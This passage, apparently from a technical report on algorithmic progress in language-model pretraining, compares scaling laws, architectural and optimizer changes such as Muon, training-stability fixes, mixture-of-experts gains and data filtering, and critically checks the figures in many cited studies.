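Comparing the two rules directly at small scale could not have revealed the mistake. The formula puts the difference in loss at about 0.002 at 10^19 FLOP and only about 0.03 at 10^20 FLOP, while Kaplan and colleagues estimated that repeating a run with different random starting values changed the loss by about 0.02. The overall relationship between loss and compute did not reveal the mistake either. Porian and colleagues found that the curves from the first and last rows of their table almost coincide, because poor tuning raised the measured loss of small models, the missing arithmetic understated their compute, and the two errors roughly cancelled.

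But small experiments could be used to measure the correct exponent, by tracking how the best split between model size and data changes across many sizes. Each experiment by Porian and colleagues with a fixed learning-rate schedule used about 1.5 × 10^20 FLOP, and tuning the optimizer settings took another 2 × 10^20, for a total of about a thousandth of GPT-3's training compute. They used budgets of at most 2.6 × 10^19 FLOP to predict the best model size for Chinchilla's budget, which is 23,000 times larger. Their prediction was within 15% of Chinchilla's actual size.

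Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, needed even less compute. They rewrote the Chinchilla formula to leave out embeddings and simulated 20 models over the range of sizes Kaplan and colleagues had used. The fitted exponent was 0.74 with the original constants and 0.78 with the corrected ones, although the simulated models obeyed the Chinchilla formula by construction. They then trained five models with fewer than 5 million parameters each. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. Five runs of this size take about 3 × 10^16 FLOP in total, by C ≈ 6ND.

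Pearce and Song conclude that the embeddings explain most of the difference between the two rules. Porian and colleagues, whose experiments were about a thousand times larger, attribute less of it to embeddings and find a substantial role for warmup and tuning. Pearce and Song's results partly support that role. When they used one learning rate for all five models instead of the best one for each, the exponent rose from 0.49 to 0.58.

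Both groups already knew the Chinchilla rule. Porian and colleagues even tuned their settings at its value of 20 tokens per parameter, although they give reasons to think this had little effect. The two groups' results show that the rule can be found with small runs, but not that researchers in 2020 would have known which details to fix. However, Porian and colleagues also found that a scaling law fitted to small runs predicted the loss at larger budgets well only when they had tuned the settings for each model size. If researchers in 2020 had seen such predictions fail, they would have had a reason to suspect their settings, even without knowing the correct rule.

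### Training past the Chinchilla point

Developers have costs besides training, and the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is best only for minimizing loss on a given training budget. The best ratio also seems to vary with the text, since Besiroglu and colleagues cite work in which it was lower for cleaner data.

The rule's main omission is the compute needed to run the finished model. Each token processed takes roughly 2N FLOP, so a smaller model uses less compute every time someone runs it. According to the Chinchilla formula, a model with half the optimal number of parameters can reach the same loss if it trains on about 2.4 times as many tokens. This takes about 21% more training compute, or 26% with the corrected constants. The smaller model saves enough compute in use to make up for this once it has processed about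 1.5 times as many tokens as the larger model would have trained on, which a popular product can easily do.

Porian and colleagues say this is increasingly common for medium-sized models, citing Llama, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. The extra training compute is the same share at every scale, so it shifts the loss curve without changing its slope. The change still counts as less efficient if progress is measured only by the training compute needed to reach a given loss.

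## Normalization, position encodings, optimizers and other component changes

Most published efficiency work changes one component of training, such as a formula inside the Transformer or the rule that updates its parameters, rather than the overall plan of a training run, as replacing the LSTM and correcting Kaplan's rule did. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that these component changes together save little compute, and that the share they save is about the same at every scale. There is good evidence that the savings are small, but weaker evidence that the share is constant. Some components also matter mostly because they keep large runs from failing, a benefit that a measure of saved compute doesn't include.

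### Savings in a small Transformer

Gundlach and colleagues started with a 3.6-million-parameter Transformer, swapped out one component at a time, and retrained it on 20 tokens per parameter. They tried at least three learning rates for each version, then compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest loss that all of them reached.

- The activation function is the nonlinear step in each layer, without which the network could compute only weighted sums. SwiGLU, which multiplies each number by a learned gate, gave a gain of 1.17 over the older GeLU.
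- A position encoding supplies the order of the tokens, which attention otherwise ignores. The original Transformer added a fixed pattern of sine waves to each token's list of numbers. Rotary encoding rotates the lists by an angle that depends on position, so attention responds to the distance between two tokens. It gave a gain of 1.44.
- Normalization rescales the numbers inside the network to a standard size. Early Transformers normalized the output of each operation (post-norm), while current ones normalize its input (pre-norm). Moving to pre-norm gave a gain of 1.87. Replacing LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average, with the simpler RMSNorm gave another 1.09.
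- Three common learning-rate schedules differed by less than 5%.
- The optimizer SGD uses one learning rate for every parameter, while AdamW adjusts the step for each parameter according to the size of its recent error signals. AdamW gave a gain of 1.67 over SGD.

The gain from rotary position embeddings probably depends on sequence length. Gundlach and colleagues expect this but tested only 128-token sequences, while current models process many thousands of tokens. Biderman and colleagues earlier put the gain at 10 to 30%.

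Gundlach and colleagues measured AdamW's gain under conditions that favour SGD. They used a batch of 64 sequences, following recent advice on how to make SGD work, and found it "nearly impossible" to scale SGD with batches above 128. Large developers need much bigger batches to spread the work over thousands of chips, so for them SGD would probably need far more than 1.67 times the compute.

The main evidence for constant gains is that the Modern and Retro Transformers, which differ in activation function, position encoding, normalization and schedule, had nearly equal exponents in the scaling runs. Even if the small difference is real, the gain would grow by a factor of only about 1.1 for each tenfold increase in compute, compared with 2.4 for the Transformer's gain over the LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues also scaled up Transformers trained with SGD and found almost the same slope as with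 AdamW.

They infer that none of the four changes has much effect on the exponent by itself. This doesn't quite follow, because they only tested the four together across model sizes, and a gain that grows with scale could cancel one that shrinks. The runs also stop at 29 million parameters.

### Why the gains do not multiply

If the changes worked independently, their gains would multiply. The activation function, position encoding and two normalization steps give 1.17 × 1.44 × 1.87 × 1.09, or about 3.4×, and a few percent from the schedule brings this to the 3.55× that Gundlach and colleagues predict. They measured a gain of only 1.33× between the Retro and Modern Transformers.

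Their explanation is that each ablation puts one old component into a model whose other parts are modern, so the component looks worse than it was in its own time. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might do far worse than it did in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it. How well an optimizer works also depends on the rest of the model. Adam helps Transformers, but most of the best LSTMs used SGD or RMSProp.

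Gundlach and colleagues also make a comparison that includes the step from the LSTM to the Retro Transformer. Multiplying all the gains predicts 21.7, but the measured gain is 7.9. This larger gap adds no new evidence of interaction. Gains between successive designs always multiply when measured at the same loss, because each is a ratio of two amounts of compute. The step from the LSTM therefore contributes the same factor of about 6 to both the prediction (6 × 3.55) and the measurement (6 × 1.33), and the whole shortfall comes from the four component changes.

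The size of the shortfall depends on the method. The 1.33 comes from lines fitted to models of many sizes, but Gundlach and colleagues note that individual training curves give 2.7. The predicted 3.55 also comes from individual models, so 2.7 is arguably the fairer comparison. By that comparison, the prediction is too high by a factor of 1.3, rather than the factor of 2.7 that results from using 1.33. Their historical total of 3,360 includes a factor of 2.6 for all scale-invariant changes, which appears to be 1.33 times an assumed 2 for mixture-of-experts models. Replacing 1.33 with 2.7 would roughly double the total.

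Either way, the component changes add up to a small gain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, allows another factor of 2 for tricks that Gundlach and colleagues didn't test, and guesses at a combined gain of less than 10 times from all improvements to the learning algorithm since 2018 other than the Transformer. Its author admits to not being an expert on the subject.

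### Sorting changes by dependence on compute

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, had already tried to sort innovations into compute-dependent and compute-independent ones. They classed the Transformer, mixture-of-experts models and two more efficient forms of attention as compute-dependent, and layer normalization, rotary encoding and FlashAttention as compute-independent. FlashAttention does the same arithmetic as ordinary attention but moves less data around the chip, so it saves time but not FLOP.

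They tested some of these on nanoGPT, a simple open-source copy of GPT-2, in versions with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Every model trained on web text for 50,000 steps, compared with about 600,000 for a full run. The gain is 50,000 divided by the number of steps the changed model needed to match the baseline's final loss. If the changed model never matched that loss, they compared how many steps each model took to reach the changed model's best loss.

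| Change | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention (parallel attention operations share some of their parameters) | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention (each token attends to only some earlier ones) | 0.52 | 0.96 |

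Sanderson and colleagues conclude that compute-independent changes give gains of up to 3.5 times, so a developer whose access to chips is frozen could still make progress. But the 3.5-times gain was for the smaller model, and the combined gain fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. Taken literally, this means the gains from these changes shrink with scale. The cause may be the length of training. Both models trained for the same number of steps, so the larger one probably saw less than half as much text per parameter, and neither was close to fully trained.

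Two of the reported gains in the compute-dependent group are inconsistent with the reported losses. In the larger model, sparse attention reached a loss of 3.418, well below the baseline's 3.542. A model that beats the baseline's loss within 50,000 steps must have a gain of at least 1, but the reported gain is 0.96. Multi-query attention has the same inconsistency, though by a tiny margin. If the losses are right, both changes had already stopped hurting performance at 110 million parameters, which would slightly strengthen the case for scale dependence.

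The gains nearly multiplied in these experiments. Multiplying the three separate gains gives a combined gain of 3.65 for the smaller model and 1.92 for the larger, close to the measured 3.48 and 1.80. Sanderson and colleagues added new components to an old design, while Gundlach and colleagues put old components into a new one. The car analogy suggests that the mismatch would be worse in the second case.

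### Muon at several model sizes

Muon, an optimizer that many developers now use instead of AdamW, is the best test of whether gains stay constant at larger scale. AdamW treats each entry of a parameter matrix separately, whereas Muon averages the recent gradients for the whole matrix and then makes the result nearly orthogonal, so that the update has about the same strength in every direction.

Moonshot AI reported in 2025 that the Muon optimizer needs about half as much compute as AdamW, a result that *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) repeats. In separate experiments, *Muon* (2025) found that the optimizer needed 48 to 52% of AdamW's FLOP, with slightly larger savings in larger models. Those experiments ran Muon with settings carried over from AdamW.

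In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) suspected that such results came from badly tuned baselines. Many papers use GPT-3's training recipe, and changing only its learning rate made AdamW about twice as fast on a 100-million-parameter model. The team therefore tuned AdamW and ten other optimizers separately, on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters and with one to eight times the usual 20 tokens per parameter. They calculated each optimizer's gain by fitting a curve to AdamW's losses and estimating how much data AdamW would need to match that optimizer's loss.

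No optimizer beat AdamW by more than about 1.4 times. The gain for Muon and related optimizers fell from 1.4 times in the smallest models to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters, where Muon no longer improved the average score on ten benchmarks (67.0, against 67.2 for AdamW). A scaling law fitted to 16 runs predicted that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. The shrinking gain described earlier comes from this comparison.

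There are reasons to doubt that prediction. With a scaling exponent near 0.1 and a reducible loss near 1, a 1.1× gain changes the loss by only about 0.01. Wen and colleagues treated any setting whose loss was within 0.0064 of the best as good enough when deciding which settings to retune at larger sizes. They also used smaller models to predict the best settings for 1.2 billion parameters, and describe fully checking those settings only for AdamW. A slightly wrong learning rate for Muon could account for much of the decline.

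Other experiments don't show a decline with scale. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) puts the saving at 10 to 15% of tokens across five model sizes from 100 million to 4 billion parameters. Hägele, Hernández-Cano and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction*, tested a version of Muon that updates the size and the direction of each matrix separately. It needed about half of AdamW's compute throughout their range of roughly 10^19 to 2 × 10^20 FLOP. They tuned the learning rates only on the smallest model and scaled them up by formula, and they say they didn't check whether the formula for the baselines holds for Muon.

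| Source | Model size (parameters) | Gain over AdamW | Trend with size |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Muon* | several sizes | about 2 | grows slightly |
| Wen and colleagues | 130 million to 1.2 billion | 1.4 to 1.1 | shrinks |
| *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* | 100 million to 4 billion | 1.1 to 1.2 | about constant |
| Hägele and colleagues (modified Muon) | 270 to 810 million active | about 2 | about constant |

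*SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports the largest comparison, with runs of up to about 5 × 10^22 FLOP. The runs trained mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, with 3 billion and 8 billion active parameters. Muon matched or beat AdamW on benchmarks at the normal batch size, and improved further with larger batches while AdamW did not. The comparison does not give a compute-equivalent gain, but it suggests that Muon hasn't fallen behind AdamW at the scale where Wen and colleagues' extrapolation predicts it would.

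Batch size may explain part of the disagreement. Wen and colleagues trained on batches of at least 400,000 tokens. Semenov and colleagues, whose concurrent benchmark ranked some variants of AdamW above Muon, did most of their tuning with batches of 20,000 or 100,000 tokens. Muon's advantage seems to hold steady or grow as batches get larger. Larger runs generally use larger batches, so the advantage could grow with scale for that reason alone. In that case, a small laboratory that trains on small batches would underestimate Muon's advantage in larger runs.

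Tuning can even reverse how a gain changes with scale. *Tune the Baseline First* (Xin, 2026) compared two ways of applying weight decay, a steady shrinking of the parameters, in Muon runs with 1.9 to 15 million active parameters. With the same settings for both, the newer method needed 1.52 times less compute, and its lead in loss fell from 0.035 to 0.024 bits per byte as the models grew. With separately tuned settings, the lead was much smaller but grew with model size, from 0.0036 to 0.0051. These are tiny differences in tiny models, but most of the optimizer literature is about gains of 1.1 to 1.5 times.

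Muon's gain also depends on whether it is measured by data or by training time. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon beat AdamW in every comparison on equal data, but AdamW was ahead by training time on the two language models, because Muon's own calculations took more than half of that time. Wen and colleagues cite work that brings this overhead below 10%. The overhead is harder to control with large matrices, because the computation in Muon's matrix step grows roughly with the cube of the matrix width, while the computation needed to process a token grows only with the square. *Dion3* (2026) attributes Moonshot's success partly to a mixture-of-experts design that kept most matrices small even at a trillion parameters, and partly to older software that happened to divide the work in a way that suited Muon.

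In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) found that with enough pretraining data, models pretrained with AdamW do better after fine-tuning than models pretrained with Muon. Larger models reach this point with fewer tokens per parameter. An optimizer could therefore improve pretraining loss by a constant factor at every scale, while its effect on the quality of the finished model reverses with scale.

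The evidence supports a gain for Muon of between 1.1 and 2. The uncertainty about its size is larger than any trend with scale, and there is no sign that the gain grows with scale as the Transformer's gain over the LSTM does.

### Changes that keep large runs from failing

Some changes save almost no compute in a small test but prevent failure in a large run. Attention scores each earlier token by multiplying two lists of numbers, the query and the key, and a softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. If the scores grow very large, softmax gives nearly all the weight to one token, and training can break down. QK-normalization limits this growth by rescaling the queries and keys before multiplying them.

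*Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2023) shows that QK-normalization matters more at scale, because without it the learning rate at which training diverges falls as models grow. With it, a 1.2-billion-parameter model trained at an extremely high learning rate of 0.3. Raising the learning rate causes the same failure in small models. *Methods of improving LLM training stability* (2024) adds a cap on the softmax and reports stable training at 1.5 times the learning rate that QK-normalization alone allows.

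Compute-equivalent gain is a poor measure of changes that stabilize training. In a small run at an ordinary learning rate, the gain from QK-normalization may be close to 1, so an ablation would suggest dropping it. In a large run, the model without it might diverge, and the gain would have no finite value. Developers would probably lower the learning rate before giving up, and would then need extra compute because the model learns more slowly. A stability fix can therefore act like a gain that grows with scale, even if it makes no difference in small models. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that RMSNorm and learning-rate schedules "materially improve stability" despite their modest savings.

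*Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports sudden jumps in the loss of MIST, a model trained on chemical structures, when its developers used a large dataset with bigger batches and more steps. The loss did not recover on its own, so continuing a run after a jump would have wasted the remaining compute. After examining the weight matrices and testing a range of designs and settings, the developers stopped the jumps with two changes. They switched from post-norm to pre-norm, and they lowered beta2 so that the optimizer's running average of squared gradients discounted old values faster. Pre-norm also gave a gain of 1.87 in the 3.6-million-parameter Transformer, which saves about half the compute. That small ablation did not show that pre-norm can also help keep a larger run from failing.

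*mHC* (2025) tested hyper-connections in language models at 27 billion parameters. Hyper-connections replace the Transformer's single path of residual connections with several parallel paths that the model learns to mix, and training can become severely unstable if the mixing is unrestricted (*Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections*, 2026). *mHC* requires the weights in each row and column of the mixing matrix to add up to 1, which stabilized training and gave a final loss 0.021 below that of the ordinary design. Averaged over eight benchmarks, the ordinary model scored 53.1, the unrestricted version 56.7 and the restricted version 57.6. Instability therefore reduced the unrestricted version's advantage but did not eliminate it.

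Unstable runs also waste compute that a scaling curve leaves out, so a method that avoids loss spikes saves more compute than its loss curve suggests. *K2-V2* (2025), from the Institute of Foundation Models, describes a pretraining run in which most loss spikes came in the first 40% of training. The team restarted from checkpoints, abandoned branches that had diverged, and joined the successful pieces into one curve. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports similar rollbacks in a family of models with up to 375 billion parameters, where spikes persisted late into training. Moonshot's Kimi K2, which is unrelated, trained on 15.5 trillion tokens with no loss spikes, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). It used Muon with QK-clip, which limits the growth of the query and key weights.

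Short training runs can also miss instabilities. In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026), adding learnable scaling factors to RMSNorm greatly reduced fast loss spikes in five matched pairs of runs and eliminated them in one 162-million-parameter model. But models with these factors could still develop a slower instability late in long runs, which would not have appeared in a run stopped after warmup.

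## Mixture-of-experts models

Gundlach and colleagues credit mixture-of-experts models with a constant 2-fold gain, the largest they count as scale-invariant. They took this figure from earlier literature and did not measure it themselves. Two groups that have since trained hundreds of models report gains of 7-fold and 20-fold, and both find that the gain grows with scale. Using 7 in place of 2 would raise the estimated saving up to 2023 from 3,360-fold to about 12,000-fold, much closer to the historical estimate of 22,000-fold.

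### How the design works

In an ordinary, or dense, Transformer, every token passes through every parameter. Most of the parameters are in the feed-forward networks, which transform the output of attention in each layer. A mixture-of-experts model replaces each feed-forward network with many parallel ones, called experts, and a small router. The router scores every expert for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. The layer adds up their outputs, weighted by the scores. Some designs also have a shared expert that processes every token.

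A mixture-of-experts model has many parameters but uses only a few of them, called the active parameters, to process each token. Ant Group's Ling-mini-beta has 17.5 billion parameters, of which 0.85 billion are active. Each layer has 384 experts and uses 12 of them, plus a shared one, for each token. Training compute depends mainly on the active parameters, so the rest take up memory but add little computation. However, each expert learns only from the tokens it receives, so these models need more text to train well.

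### Three measurements

Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, trained more than 100 models on C4 with 3 to 85 million active parameters and 16 to 130 billion tokens. In the main experiments, each layer had 64 times as many expert parameters as a token used. They varied the granularity G, which is the width of an ordinary feed-forward network divided by the width of one expert. At G = 16, each expert is a sixteenth of the usual size and each token visits 16 of them, so the number of active parameters stays the same. They fitted

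L = c + (g/G^γ + a)/N^α + b/D^β

where N is the total number of parameters outside the embeddings and D the number of training tokens.

| Constant | Mixture of experts | Dense |
|---|---|---|
| c | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| a | 18.1 | 16.3 |
| α | 0.115 | 0.126 |
| b | 30.8 | 26.7 |
| β | 0.147 | 0.127 |
| g | 2.1 | – |
| γ | 0.58 | – |

From these fits, they calculate that a mixture-of-experts model trained with 10^20 FLOP matches a dense model trained with 20 times as much compute, and that this factor exceeds 40 beyond 10^25 FLOP. The published coefficients, which are rounded, reproduce the factor of 20 but give only about 30 at 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

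Either way, the gain grows slowly with compute. When developers divide compute optimally at a fixed granularity, the scaling exponent is αβ/(α+β), or 0.0645 for the mixture of experts and 0.0632 for the dense model. This is a difference of only 2%, whereas the Transformer's exponent exceeded the LSTM's by 39%. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), a theoretical analysis, also finds conditions under which adding experts mainly changes a scaling law's constants rather than its exponents.

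Some of the growth comes from the router, whose compute grows with the model's width, while the experts' compute grows with the square of the width. Dividing a layer into smaller experts therefore adds relatively less compute in larger models. At a granularity (G) of 16, routing takes about a third of the compute in a model 384 units wide but a tenth in one with a billion active parameters. As a result, the best granularity rises from 8 (512 experts per layer) at 3 × 10^18 FLOP to 64 (4,096 experts per layer) at 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

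However, the largest runs used about 2 × 10^19 FLOP, so the 20-fold gain is extrapolated to a dense run about 100 times larger than any in the study. Every dense model was also trained on at least 190 tokens per parameter, far from the compute-optimal ratio. The fitted irreducible loss of 0.47 is hard to believe, because Gundlach and colleagues found about 1.9 on the same text with the same tokenizer. By 6 × 10^24 FLOP, the formula predicts a loss of 1.5, which is impossible if the irreducible loss is about 1.9. The 40-fold gain is therefore much less reliable than the 20-fold one.

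Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained over 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters, using about 10^18 to 3 × 10^20 FLOP for the main comparisons. Their budgets count only the forward pass, in which the model makes its predictions, and so are about a third of the usual figure. They fitted rules for the best learning rate and batch size at each budget, separately for dense and mixture-of-experts models. Their formula for the gain is

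gain = Â^(1.23 - 0.0761·log₁₀C - 0.117·log₂G + 0.0167·(log₂G)²)

Here Â is approximately A + 0.016, where A is the share of experts that are active. These logarithm bases reproduce the paper's predictions. G is now defined as twice the model's width divided by the expert's width, so an expert of the ordinary size has G = 0.5. The gain is largest at G ≈ 11 at every budget, whereas Krajewski and colleagues found that finer experts kept lowering the loss over most of the range they tested.

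| Compute C (forward pass only, FLOP) | 3.1% of experts active, G = 12 | 20% active, G = 12 | 3.1% active, ordinary-size experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 2.9 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| 10^20 | 4.6 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 10^22 | 7.2 | 2.7 | 2.6 |

The last column is only a rough indication, because it extends the formula beyond the tested range, which started at G = 2. It suggests that older mixture-of-experts models, with a few large experts, might have had a gain close to the factor of 2 that Gundlach and colleagues assume. They say that newer recipes for increasing the number of experts may be scale-dependent, but leave them out because they came after the period studied. If so, the factor of 2 could be about right for 2023 and too low for later models.

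Tian and colleagues tested the 7-fold gain by training Ling-mini-beta and a dense model with 7.1 times as many active parameters (6.1 billion) on the same trillion tokens. The final losses differed by about 0.01, and the average benchmark scores were 45.5 for Ling-mini-beta and 44.0 for the dense model. This is good evidence for a large gain at one scale, but the evidence that the gain grows with scale comes from the smaller runs.

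In *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource*, Li, Xuyang and colleagues (2025) made a stricter comparison by giving mixture-of-experts and dense models the same total number of parameters and the same compute. They trained nearly 200 models with about 2 billion parameters and over 50 with about 7 billion, after tuning the shape, learning rate and batch size of both kinds. At both sizes, the best mixture-of-experts model had about 20% of its parameters active.

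At 2 billion parameters, the mixture of experts had an error 0.0064 bits per character lower than a dense model with equal compute, and 0.0049 higher than a dense model with 1.8 times the compute. Interpolating between the two dense models gives a compute gain of about 1.4 times. The mixture of experts also needed 4.6 times as much text. At 7 billion parameters, it beat a dense model with 1.9 times its compute on 12 of 16 benchmarks. When it was limited to reusing the smaller amount of text that the equal-compute dense model had seen, it won on only 4, although its validation error was still lower than the equal-compute model's.

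### Why the estimates differ

Li and colleagues find a smaller gain mainly because they limit total parameters. In the other two studies, a mixture-of-experts model can have dozens of times as many parameters as it uses per token, and most of the advantage comes from those extra parameters. Without such a limit, Tian and colleagues found that the loss kept falling as they activated a smaller share of experts, down to 0.8%, the lowest share they tried. When the total is fixed, a very sparse model has too few active parameters to use its compute well unless it trains on far more text.

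Compute-equivalent gain counts only FLOP, so the larger estimates fit its definition better. But a developer short of memory would get a gain closer to the one Li and colleagues measured.

This doesn't explain why Krajewski and colleagues find a 20-fold gain and Tian and colleagues a much smaller one. Tian and colleagues offer three explanations: a different definition of granularity, a different share of active experts, and their own tuning of the learning rate and batch size. The second can be checked with their formula. At the compute of the 20-fold estimate, with the best granularity and 1/64 of the experts active, the formula gives a gain of 5 to 7, depending on which model's compute C refers to. With 1/32 active, as in their own baseline, the 5 falls only to about 4. The share of active experts therefore accounts for little of the difference.

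Dividing experts finely doesn't explain it either. In the formula by Krajewski and colleagues, experts of ordinary size already give a gain of about 11 at 2 × 10^20 FLOP, and finer division roughly doubles that gain.

That leaves the dense baseline and the long extrapolation as the most likely causes. Krajewski and colleagues used a maximum learning rate of 0.0002 for every model, dense or not, at every size. In the optimizer experiments above, changing only the learning rate of a common recipe made AdamW twice as fast, so a poorly tuned baseline could plausibly account for a factor of 2. Extrapolating the fitted curves might account for the rest. The estimate from Tian and colleagues is probably better, although they varied one design choice at a time and might have missed interactions. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) compares five earlier scaling laws,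 none of which includes all four of total parameters, active parameters, amount of training text and expert size.

The amount of training text can determine whether the advantage of mixture-of-experts models over dense models grows or shrinks with scale. In 2022, Aidan Clark and colleagues concluded that dense models would overtake mixture-of-experts models at large sizes. They trained every model on the same 130 billion tokens. Larger models are undertrained on a fixed amount of text, and this hurts mixture-of-experts models more than dense ones. Krajewski and colleagues varied the amount of text and found that the advantage grew with scale. Both trends may be real, but only the second applies to developers who increase their training text as they scale up their models.

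All of these gains are in FLOP, and mixture-of-experts models often use chips less efficiently than dense models do. Li and colleagues explain that balancing the load between experts and spreading them over many chips interfere with the large matrix multiplications that chips do fastest. If a mixture-of-experts model used its chips half as efficiently as a dense one, a FLOP gain of 1.4 would become a loss in training time, while a gain of 7 would shrink to 3.5. Krajewski and colleagues found large savings in training time on Nvidia A100 cards, but in a small model the best granularity by training time was 8, because at 16 the routing overhead outweighed the benefit.

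Forethought uses the 7-fold and 20-fold estimates to argue that Gundlach and colleagues understate how much of past progress depended on scale. The evidence supports this for recent designs, but the mixture-of-experts gain grows only modestly with scale. By the formula from Tian and colleagues, with 3.1% of experts active, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies this gain by about 1.26, whereas it multiplies the Transformer's gain over the LSTM by 2.4.

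### How the rate of progress depends on the reference

Gundlach and colleagues use mixture-of-experts models to make a more general argument about measuring progress. They consider how fast algorithms would appear to improve if nobody invented anything and developers trained the same mixture-of-experts design every year, with 4.1 times as much compute as the year before, the historical trend for notable models.

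The gain over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, because the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM increases with compute. (The rounded exponents of 0.093 and 0.067 give 48% if C is the LSTM's compute and 73% if it is the Transformer's.) The gain over a dense Transformer stays at 2, a growth rate of 0%. If the reference is instead a dense Transformer that follows Kaplan's rule, the formula for M(C) above gives growth of about 67% a year between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP.

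All of these rates are correct, but they measure how quickly an old method falls behind as compute grows. A developer whose budget stayed the same would train the same model every year. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that steady exponential improvement over a fixed old algorithm doesn't guarantee any improvement over current models.

The 0% depends on the assumption that the gain from mixture-of-experts models is constant. If the gain grows with scale, the same design appears to improve even against a dense Transformer. The table uses the 63% from Gundlach and colleagues for the dense Transformer's advance over the LSTM, and C is the compute of the mixture-of-experts model.

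| Gain over a dense Transformer | Yearly growth against a dense Transformer | Yearly growth against an LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Constant at 2 (Gundlach and colleagues) | 0% | 63% |
| From 20 at 10^20 FLOP to 40 at 10^25 (Krajewski and colleagues) | 9% | about 83% |
| Formula with 3.1% of experts active, G = 12 (Tian and colleagues) | 15% | about 97% |

The rate against the LSTM rises by more than the rate against the dense Transformer because it includes two gains that increase with scale. The mixture-of-experts model's gain over the dense Transformer increases each year, so the dense run that would match it grows by more than 4.1 times a year. The Transformer's gain over the LSTM increases with the size of that dense run.

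Of the two estimates, the one with the larger gain grows more slowly, so a yearly growth rate is a poor guide to how much compute a design saves. Choosing a more recent reference reduces the apparent growth but doesn't always remove it. Measured against the dense Transformer, the design in the last row would appear to improve by 15% a year although it never changed. Detecting new invention requires comparing this year's design with last year's at the same compute, which in this example gives 0% progress in every row.

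## Filtering pretraining data

Most pretraining text comes from the web, and much of it is useless to a small model. Filtering out the worst text saves a lot of compute in small training runs, but the saving shrinks as runs grow, and in large enough runs filtering may increase the compute needed to reach the same performance.

Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data. From earlier work, they estimated that better data reduces compute by at most a factor of 3, but they left this out of their total because the estimate was so uncertain. They list data selection among the possible reasons why their total falls short of the historical estimate. This omission could matter because Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, found that in small runs, data saved more compute than model design did.

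### What the filters remove

The usual source of pretraining data is Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. DataComp for Language Models (DCLM), a 2024 project that compared ways of selecting training text, extracted 240 trillion tokens from the pages collected before 2023. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) applied DCLM's staged filters to a random sample of this pool and measured how much text each filter kept.

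| Filter | What it removes | Share of tokens it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| English | Documents that a classifier does not rate as English | 28.2% |
| Repetition | Documents with too many duplicate lines, paragraphs or phrases | 45.3% |
| Stop words | Documents with fewer than two uses of common words such as "the" and "of" | 50.4% |
| RefinedWeb | Everything above, plus documents that fail similar rules | 13% |
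| DCLM-Baseline | Duplicates and low-scoring documents left in RefinedWeb | 2.1% |

The last filter is a small classifier whose examples of good text came from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply and from a collection of instructions with answers. DCLM-Baseline keeps about 3.8 trillion tokens, or 1.6%, of the whole pool. The share is probably higher in the sample because a small sample contains fewer duplicates. Removing duplicates is worthwhile in itself. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026), repeated text that made up a tenth of the training tokens reduced the compute efficiency of models with 34 to 344 million parameters.

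It is harder to measure how much a filter reduces compute than to measure the gain from a new optimizer. Models trained on different text can't be compared by their training loss, because some text is easier to predict, so researchers compare them on benchmarks or on a fixed set of test documents. Mizrahi and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, compared over 500 models on benchmarks. They ranked documents by similarity to benchmark questions and kept the top 10%. At 10^19 to 10^22 FLOP, training on these documents needed 1.8 times less compute than training on DCLM-Baseline and 4.7 times less than training on RefinedWeb without further filtering. DCLM-Baseline therefore needed about 2.6 times less compute than RefinedWeb, close to the factor of 3 that Gundlach and colleagues assumed.

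The size of the gain depends heavily on the benchmark. Compared with text that had no further filtering, the method of Mizrahi and colleagues had a gain of 10.4 on easy science questions but only 1.8 on a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. On 39 benchmarks that the filter had not targeted, DCLM-Baseline did better than their method.

### Why the advantage shrinks

A strict filter can leave too little text to train a large model. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters needs 20 trillion tokens, or more than five passes through DCLM-Baseline. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found that the benefit of repeating text diminishes after about four passes, or epochs. The experiments on scarce text described earlier suggest that larger models may also tolerate fewer repetitions.

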